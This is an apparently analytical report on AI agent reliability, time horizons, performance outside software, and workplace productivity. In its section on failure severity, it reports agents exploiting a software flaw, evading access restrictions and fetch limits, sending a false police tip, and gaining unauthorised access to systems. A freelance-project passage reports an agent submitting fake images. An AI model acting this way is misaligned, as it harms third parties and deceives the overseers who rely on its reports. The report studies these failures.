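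On METR's tasks, agents are closer to A. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that an agent's runs at a task all have the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites an estimate that the horizon for four successes out of four is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Under the half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, it would be four times shorter, because succeeding four times in a row would be as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long. Agents therefore repeat their successes more dependably than the model predicts.

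### Fifteen models and twelve measures

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did much more than repeat runs. They took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

The researchers used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark that require an agent to browse the web, open files and reason over several steps. They also used the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from a simulated customer and succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the right state. Of the 50 airline tasks, 24 contained errors, so the researchers kept the other 26.

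Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tool calls fail at random with a 20% chance, and changed the format of the data, for example by turning 14:00 into 2:00 PM. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules. From this they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

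| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take those actions in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of its usual success rate the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when users reword their instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and a score that combines the two |
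| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe its violations are |

The formula for outcome consistency is:

C = the average, over all tasks, of (2p − 1)²

An agent's score on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. If all five of five runs succeed, the score is 1. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The formula is symmetrical, so two successes also give 0.04, one gives 0.36, and a task that the agent fails every time gets a full score of 1.

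Agent A would score 1 on this measure. Agent B's true score is 0, but with five runs per task it would score about 0.2 on average, because five coin tosses can't split evenly and are often lopsided. Scores based on five runs therefore make erratic agents look a little more consistent than they are.

Rabanser and colleagues averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. It rose only slightly over the 24 months, while success rates rose steadily. The reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA has agents use the open web, where there are many more ways to go wrong.

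Outcome consistency was low for every model, including the newest. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and on GAIA the computation they used for the same task varied a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think this may be because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways, so its approach can vary more between runs.

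Most agents were robust to tool timeouts, tool errors and changes in data format but, oddly, some did noticeably worse when a user asked for the same thing in different words. The newest models handled rewording modestly better. Rewording did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench, probably because an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question can search for the wrong thing, while the airline booking system in τ-bench gives it fewer ways to go wrong.

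Agents have become better at judging how often they succeed. Older models often claimed to be nearly certain of answers that were wrong. Recent models, especially Claude, report confidence closer to their actual success rate, although most were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. But an agent that judges its success rate well may still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. If it succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, it is right on average, but its reports are useless for deciding which answers to check. On GAIA, agents hadn't become noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the newest models were worse at it.

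The clearest gains were in safety. The most recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as refunding more than the customer had paid.

The study has limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. Its two benchmarks cover a narrow sample of what agents do, and it used only 26 airline tasks. They tried only one scaffold per benchmark, and neither was a leading product such as Claude Code or Codex. The safety results depend on another language model's judgement. They also set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each token, to zero wherever they could. This may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The newest model in the study came out in May 2026, so the study doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or other models from the second half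 of the year.

The choice of measures is also debatable. People brainstorming with an agent may want its answers to vary, and an agent that tries a different route after hitting an obstacle may be better than one that follows the same steps every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and say users can leave out the measures that don't suit their purpose.

### Learning to recover

Kwa and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They named greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes among the main causes of longer time horizons, along with better reasoning and tool use. Their evidence included the comparison of failed runs described earlier, where 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures came from repeating a failed action, compared with 2 of o1's 32.

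A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Apart from giving up early, the other kinds of failure changed much less. Poor planning or choice of tools accounted for 4 of GPT-4's failures and 6 of o1's, and mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic accounted for 6 of GPT-4's and 7 of o1's. These figures cover only failures, and o1 failed at harder tasks, so they don't show that it reasoned worse. Both samples are also small, and o1 is now two years old.

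An agent that keeps repeating a failed command will fail the task, but if it tries something else, the mistake only delays it. In the compounding formula, recovering from mistakes has the same effect as making fewer of them, so it makes sense that better recovery came with much longer horizons.

The formula also assumes that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer feeds into the next calculation. The 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. The drop was larger for gpt-oss-20b, whose success rate on the first 48 steps fell by about 32 percentage points when the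 task was extended to 96.

In a repeat of the experiment with different settings, Qwen3-8B's failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when those were the last steps and 13.4% when the task continued. Most of the increase came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the increase. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to that of a short task.

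These were small models doing sums without tools, so the effect may be weaker in the best agents. But if long tasks make each step harder, an agent that doubles its horizon must have cut its error rate per step on short tasks by more than half. The experiment also suggests that it would help to split a long job into parts and check the result of each before starting the next. This only works if a person or program can check the intermediate results.

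### More reliable at what?

Both sets of findings can be right because "reliability" means something different in each. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent more reliable if it makes fewer fatal mistakes per hour of work, which directly raises its success rate. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure aspects of reliability that a success rate doesn't capture.

An agent's consistency score can fall even when the agent improves. Suppose an older agent always fails a task and a newer one has an 80% chance of success each time. The newer agent is more useful, and its chance of succeeding five times in a row is about a third, up from zero. But if it succeeds in four runs out of five, its consistency score on that task is 0.36, while the older agent's is 1. Some of the lack of progress in consistency is therefore probably a temporary effect of agents going from never solving certain tasks to usually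 solving them. The share of tasks that an agent solves in all five runs would be a better measure of whether people can depend on it.

This doesn't account for the other weaknesses. Robustness scores compare an agent with its own normal success rate, so an agent that does badly when a user rewords a request has a problem that its average success rate doesn't show. An agent that fails to recognise its own mistakes has a weakness at any success rate below 100%.

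One objection is that enough capability would solve all of this, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks, and that developers keep making harder benchmarks as agents improve. This reply is convincing for tasks at the limit of what agents can do, but less so for shorter ones. Because 80% horizons have grown about as fast as 50% horizons, agents keep becoming dependable at tasks they once did erratically, even as they start to do harder tasks erratically.

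Users can't easily tell which tasks an agent will fail. If a person reviews everything the agent does, an unpredictable failure mostly wastes time, which is one reason coding assistants became popular while still quite unreliable. If the agent's output takes effect immediately, nobody catches the error beforehand. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

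### How bad are the failures?

Success rates treat all failures alike, but an agent that gives up has done much less harm than one that sends money to the wrong person. The safety score in the Princeton study accounts for severity. It multiplies the chance of a violation by the average severity of violations and subtracts the result from 1. But agents with very different risks can get the same score. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that does something disastrous (severity 1) in 1% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters.

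Recent incidents show what a success rate can miss. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
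- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember someone who matched a description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September. It nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

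Several of these actions closely resemble the skill that made agents better at long tasks, which is finding another way around an obstacle. GPT-4 often failed to do this and repeated the same command instead. Working around a bug is good engineering, but the agent should stop if the obstacle is a deliberate restriction. A test that checks only whether the agent obtained the data could count both workarounds as successes, and reinforcement learning based on such a test would reward both.

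Harmful behaviour, like success, can vary from run to run. In a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester would have a 79% chance of seeing no such actions in one run and a 31% chance of seeing none in five. The tester would need 13 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing them at least once.

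Much rarer failures can matter too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, though most of those transcripts gave Claude no opportunity to do such a thing. Three of the four came from an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of about one in 47,000. An evaluation of a few hundred runs would almost certainly miss a failure that rare, but a company that ran an agent a million times in similar conditions could expect about 20.

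## How well do agents cope outside software and where success is hard to score?

The longest time horizons come from software tasks that a program can score, and most other work isn't like that. How flexible agents are depends on whether they can carry their skill into new domains, such as law or graphic design, and whether they can cope with tasks that are novel, messy or open-ended. Such tasks exist in every domain, including software, where a programmer may have to choose which product to build next. Some tasks outside software, such as filling in a tax return, have clear rules and a right answer.

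Agents have improved at work outside software and at tasks where success is hard to score, but they are still far weaker at both than their software results suggest. In July 2026, the best agent tested on real freelance projects did acceptable work on about one in six. In November, METR reported that AI models had designed evaluations for its staff, who found none of them useful.

### Time horizons in other domains

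In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the time-horizon method to existing benchmarks in fields such as mathematics contests, science questions and ordinary desktop software use. METR combined published scores with recorded or estimated human completion times, and ran almost no new tests.

For some benchmarks, METR had each model's results on individual tasks, or on the easy, medium and hard groups of tasks, so it could fit its usual curve. For the rest, only an overall percentage was public, and one number can't determine both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. METR therefore assumed the average steepness from its own tasks and found the horizon at which the curve predicted the agent's actual score.

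Suppose half the tasks in a test take a person one minute and the other half take 16. An agent that scores 50% has a horizon of four minutes, two doublings from each task length. An agent that scores 90% has a horizon of about an hour and a half, much longer than any task in the test. But if success fell only half as steeply with task length, the same 90% would mean a horizon of about 15 hours. METR warns of large errors when a horizon is far from a benchmark's typical task length.

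| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer's screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

Apart from self-driving, horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. A fiftyfold gap is about 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was nearly two years behind software. If it kept up that pace, its horizon would have grown from about two minutes in March 2025 to about an hour by November 2026.

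In OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, an agent sees an image of the screen and has to operate the programs on it. People complete only 72.36% of its tasks, so an agent could match them while failing more than a quarter. OSWorld's developers found that 75% of the agent failures they examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. But agents also did badly on WebArena, which gives them the structure of a web page as text, so inaccurate clicking can't explain all their failures.

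In some domains, longer tasks aren't much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those figures would give a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because a question about a long video may require only a few moments of it. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no significant relationship with whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

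METR found exponential or slightly faster growth in every field it examined, but it could examine only fields that had benchmarks. Benchmark developers prefer tasks that are cheap to run and score, which are also easy to train on. They may also choose fields where they expect progress soon. The benchmarks mostly left out management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The similar growth rates are therefore good evidence about mathematics and science questions, but much weaker evidence about work in general.

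### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can complete freelance jobs that someone paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural drawings, animated videos, audio production and web applications. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours per project, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

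The agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human graders compare the agent's work with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate".

| Agent | Reported | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | Between the two rounds | 4.2% |
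| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |

The top score rose more than sixfold in about nine months, but some of the gain came from the scaffold and from higher spending. The July agents worked with a critic, a second agent that played a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, checked the work against the brief and sent it back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project because its tokens cost more, while the other two models had a limit of $50. American export controls cut Fable 5's test short at 218 projects. If it had failed all of the remaining 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models.

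These scores are far lower than one might expect from METR's time horizons. By May 2026, METR had measured a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours on software tasks, longer than the median project in the Index. If that horizon applied to the Index's projects, the best agents would have completed more than half of them. 新智元 also reports that human working time, which predicts difficulty well in programming, did not predict it across the Index's much more varied projects.

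Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried AI graders. They ranked the models in roughly the right order but scored them much too high, overrating GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8 by about two and a half. Judging the work properly requires many of the skills the agents lacked when they did it. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a grader could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

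### Professional and office tasks

Agents do much better on some professional work. APEX-Agents, a benchmark by the company Mercor, tests them on investment banking, corporate law and management consulting tasks that take several hours and use Google's office software. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5% (±4.7 percentage points), and Claude Opus 5.5 has 73.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

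This is strong evidence that agents' abilities extend beyond software. The results differ from the Remote Labor Index's partly because APEX-Agents' leaders include newer models, but the kind of work probably matters more. Bankers, lawyers and consultants mostly produce documents and spreadsheets, which language models handle well, while many of the Index's projects depend on how something looks or sounds.

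Epoch AI, a research institute, has tested agents on its own staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. These tasks require an agent to gather context and use several tools, and Epoch holds agents to the same standards as its employees. In February 2026, AI failed every task that one Epoch researcher tried to hand over to it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on a larger set of tasks.

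That 65% is the share of points earned on a marking scheme, not the share of tasks completed. A research plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements might save a researcher a lot of time, or it might be useless because the missing third includes the main question. In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met Epoch's employee standard (Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Agents have improved a lot since February, but partial credit can make them look closer to replacing an employee than they are.

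### Unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an agent copes with novelty, using small interactive games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the aim by playing. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold that the organisers use for every company's models, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own scaffold, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Reports of the launch, such as Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gave the higher figure and described the benchmark as completely saturated.

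Both numbers are valid, and the higher one fairly measures what Astra can do with software that suits it. The lower one is better for comparing models. It is probably also better for judging how well Astra adapts by itself, because engineers who design a scaffold for a particular kind of puzzle have already done some of the adapting. This objection to the higher number is much weaker if OpenAI's scaffold works equally well on other unfamiliar tasks.

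Even 62.7% shows that agents can handle some unfamiliar tasks. But each game responds immediately to every move, its rules stay fixed, and a program can check whether the player has won. An agent starting an unfamiliar job at a company has none of these advantages.

### Messy tasks

In METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues tried to measure messiness by scoring their longer tasks on 16 factors that make real work harder than a typical test. These included whether the task was novel, whether resources were limited, and whether the environment changed while the agent was working.

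Agents did worse on the messier tasks than on tidier ones that took people equally long. But they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. If this pattern holds generally, agents will become able to do messy tasks too, but later than tidy ones of the same length.

Records of individual runs suggest why agents do worse on messier tasks. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, agents had to guess a hidden mathematical function and had few chances to test their guesses, whereas in programming they can run their code as often as they need. Agents also tended not to look for helpful information. In one task, they could read a guide to an unfamiliar programming interface, but they typically guessed how it worked and opened the guide only after an error. In another, they had to read a file in an unknown format and tried one format after another, but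 none ran the standard command that identifies it.

Those agents are now old, and newer ones may be better at this. The larger problem is that the study scored every task automatically, even the messiest. Kwa and colleagues point out that realistic tasks rarely have automatic scores and often involve working with others. Their tasks range from very tidy to moderately messy, so the similar trends within that range are only weak evidence about work that a program can't score.

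The Remote Labor Index's critic partly makes up for the lack of tests by giving the agent feedback to respond to. Its usefulness depends on whether it can recognise good work, and the AI graders' overly high scores are a reason to doubt that it can.

### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's November 2026 report included a few tasks in which the hard part is judgement. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

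Designing an evaluation is a good test of open-ended ability because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring, foresee how a model might cheat, and choose tasks that are neither too easy nor impossible. A program can check that the evaluation runs, but not whether anyone would learn something new from its results. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this kind of task, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Even so, the researchers didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

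The philosophy task probably used a dataset that METR had already included in its September tests of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure reasoning about questions that have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, such as whether people have free will. The researchers reasoned that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether a particular objection is any good, so they collected 951 critiques of written positions and had human experts rate each one on qualities such as strength, correctness and clarity.

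One position is that a moral conclusion can be derived from two facts. Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and everything she believes is true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, though plausible, because the premise only reports what someone believes, and a person can accept the report without accepting the belief. The experts gave the critique an overall score of 0 or close to it. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9 out of 1 for strength and full marks for correctness. A better critique is that the second premise contains the "ought", since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this one 0.95 or more. Cooper and colleagues describe Opus 4's mistake as typical, in that the model reached a conclusion without thinking much.

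One of their measures of a model's performance compares critiques of the same position in pairs:

Loss = (sum of the gaps in human scores over all the pairs the model ranks in the wrong order) ÷ (total number of pairs)

If the experts score three critiques 0, 0.4 and 1, there are three pairs. A model that swaps the two weakest has a loss of 0.4/3, or about 0.13. A model that reverses the order has a loss of (0.4 + 0.6 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Ranking a terrible critique above an excellent one therefore adds much more to the loss than swapping two similar ones. The final score is the average over all positions.

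In the researchers' early experiments, generally more capable models also tended to be better at this. Letting a model reason at length before answering didn't usually help, although it has helped enormously in mathematics and programming. This suggests that longer reasoning is less useful when a model can't check whether each step is right. The experiments used 2025 models and a simple prompt, and models reasoned more thoroughly when the prompt included examples, so newer models may benefit more from longer reasoning.

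A model can also score badly on this test without reasoning badly, because the test measures agreement with a small group of people. Co-author Emery Cooper rated almost all of the critiques, and for most of them hers is probably the only rating. A model that reasoned better than Cooper would lose points where the two disagreed. Conversely, a model could score well by recognising writing style, because the dataset's model-written critiques are mostly weak and its long human-written ones mostly strong. Neither problem affects the Aunt Dahlia example, where the experts' explanation is plainly better.

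METR has found similar weaknesses in a research setting. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

### Is ability spreading, or staying where answers can be checked?

Optimists can read these results as showing that agents' abilities are spreading to every kind of work, with some kinds a year or two behind others. Sceptics can read them as showing that progress is concentrated where a program can check the answer, because reinforcement learning is easiest to use there, and that agents' abilities in other kinds of work will keep falling further behind.

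On both readings, agents are worse at messy work today, but the readings differ on how fast agents are improving at it. Suppose the horizon for messy tasks is one-tenth of the horizon for tidy ones. If both double every 3.6 months, the messy horizon will reach today's tidy horizon in a year, but the tidy horizon will still be ten times as long. If the messy horizon takes twice as long to double, the tidy horizon will be about 32 times as long after a year and 100 times as long after two. A low score on a messy task is therefore consistent with both readings, and we need at least two measurements of the same kind of work, taken at different times, to tell them apart.

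Mathematics shows how far progress can go when answers can be checked. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, according to Latent.Space. It also set a mathematics record of 170 on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But even checkable fields don't all advance together. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

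The pattern of recent gains also supports the sceptical reading. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up it found, mostly in programming and mathematics, may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 but limited the claim to verifiable tasks.

However, agents have also improved quickly at several kinds of work that can't be scored automatically. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, where people have to grade every project, rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about nine months. On Epoch's staff tasks, agents went from complete failure to 65% of the available points in eight months, though the two sets of tasks weren't the same. Models also got noticeably better at designing evaluations in a year.

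The difficulty of scoring success also doesn't explain every weakness. Programs score OSWorld's tasks, yet agents' time horizons for computer use in 2025 were dozens of times shorter than for software, partly because agents couldn't click accurately. Some failures on freelance projects may also come from poor vision or trouble with specialist software, and better vision could fix some of these without any improvement in judgement.

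The evidence favours the optimistic view that agents can carry their skills into new domains. They are already good at tasks in law, banking and consulting, and they have improved quickly at the other work people have tested, with self-driving the main exception. The gap between domains is still large and may take years to close in some.

It is too early to say how fast agents are improving at open-ended judgement. METR has only a few such tasks, and most of the human completion times in its new suite are estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is real progress, but two verbal ratings a year apart can't give a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Each new measurement needs experts to read and score the work, and few people are qualified to do that for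 a task like designing evaluations.

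## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

Gains on tests carry over to real work, but they are much smaller there. Agents at OpenAI now complete on their own nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers give them, twice the share of seven months earlier. On tests, the best public models succeed about as often at tasks roughly ten times as long.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over

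The most detailed workplace figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how coding agents are changing the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents completed a task with no human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
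| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varies a lot by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

Nobody timed people doing these tasks. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* post (September 2026) describes the original method. OpenAI used an "agentic classifier" to determine whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked, and sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a human would take. It left out tasks whose outcome it could not establish. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison.

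Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably favours the agents. When nobody can tell whether a task succeeded, the goal was often vague, and agents do worse at vague tasks. Requiring success without any help works against them, since an agent that needs one hint in a six-hour job has still saved someone most of a day. In the six months before the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The range refers to human working time, although Fortune (2026) described it as the time the agents took.

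The trend in success rates is harder to interpret than the levels because researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 52%. If they learn from experience and shift the mix to 80% monitoring, it rises to 68% even though the agents haven't improved. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where monitoring was one of the uses of agents that grew notably between January and August.

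The opposite can also happen, because people who come to trust an agent will give it harder work, which lowers its success rate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that among Codex users with individual accounts, the share who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Comparing success rates on tasks of similar length removes some of this effect, but two tasks that take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

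OpenAI warns that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. But the success rate doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other, and only a drastic change in delegation could explain that on its own, so the agents have probably improved a good deal.

### From success rates to a horizon

METR's formula can turn OpenAI's percentages into rough time horizons. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones, or about twice as long. In March, that doubling halved the odds of success, which gives a slope (β) of about 1. In October, it cut the odds by only 37%, for a slope of about 0.66. The table compares the horizons from these fitted slopes with those from a fixed slope of 0.86, which makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon.

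| Calculation | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, fitted slope | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, fitted slope | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, fixed slope | 39 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.6 months |
| 80% horizon, fixed slope | 8 minutes | 30 minutes | 3.6 months |

The 50% horizons are fairly reliable because October's success rates were close to 50%. The 80% horizons are guesswork because they depend on how agents do at tasks much shorter than any in the two bands. Depending on the slope, the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time has either barely grown since March or nearly quadrupled.

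### Naam's comparison with the tests

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that workplace data discredit the famous test-based charts. At 80% success, Naam finds that test-based horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's, which Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from extrapolating METR's chart.

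The test-based horizons in these ratios are estimates, not direct measurements by METR. Naam converts a model's score on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks (ECI) into the METR horizon expected for that score. For the ratios of 33 and 41, Naam compares each company's internal data with the estimate for the corresponding model. A second comparison uses the most capable models as of September 1, whose estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

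Dividing 26.7 hours by those two ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Multiplying these by 33 and 41 gives test-based horizons of six to seven hours for the matched models, assuming Naam used the same internal figures in both comparisons.

The 12-minute figure looks reasonable, if a little low compared with the 16 to 30 minutes calculated above. The 26.7-hour figure looks much too high. In November, METR put the *50%* horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. Since 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter, theirs would be up to about 4.5 to 7 hours. The ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore probably several times too large, while the ratios of 33 and 41 are consistent with METR's own results.

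Even the ratio of 33 falls to about 13 if OpenAI's true 80% horizon is half an hour. The ratio also depends on the success rate used. At 50% success, the horizon is 27 hours on METR's tests and a little over two hours at OpenAI, a ratio of 11 or 12.

Much of the remaining gap may come from differences in whose working time METR and OpenAI use. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers on a small set of changes to its own software. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) also says top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster than the people it timed. OpenAI refers only to the time "a human" would take. If its estimates are for researchers who know the company's code, a task it lists as taking two hours could take one of METR's testers ten hours or more. Adjusting for this difference would reduce a ratio of 33 to between about 2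 and 7.

One of the three objections Naam's article lists is that ECI might not be the ideal measure. This is a serious problem for the 26.7-hour figure but less so for the matched comparison, which roughly agrees with METR's measurements. Another is that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain why the most capable models compare so much better with the internal data than the matched models do, but it can't explain a gap between how a company's models perform on tests and at work. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published as much detail, and urges it to publish more.

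The third objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. Suppose 15% of what researchers hand over can't be done, perhaps because the data they need doesn't exist. An agent would then have to succeed at 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.86, this would cut its 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, but its 50% horizon by only a third. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore account for much of the gap at 80%. Employers have reason to count such tasks because they are part of real work, but people would fail at them too, and METR's tests mostly consist of tasks that somebody has completed.

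Naam is right that a test-based horizon badly overstates the length of the jobs people can leave an agent to do unsupervised. The data give much weaker support to the claim that the gap between the two keeps growing. With a fixed slope, OpenAI's internal horizons doubled about every 3.6 months, close to the pace on METR's tests.

### Developers with and without AI

Success rates measure what agents finish alone. Employers also want to know whether people get more done with AI than without it, which METR has tested in two randomised trials.

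The first study used data from February to June 2025. Experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a time horizon of an hour on METR's tests at the time, so agents could do a good deal on their own and still slow down developers who knew their projects well.

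That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who between them worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
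| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

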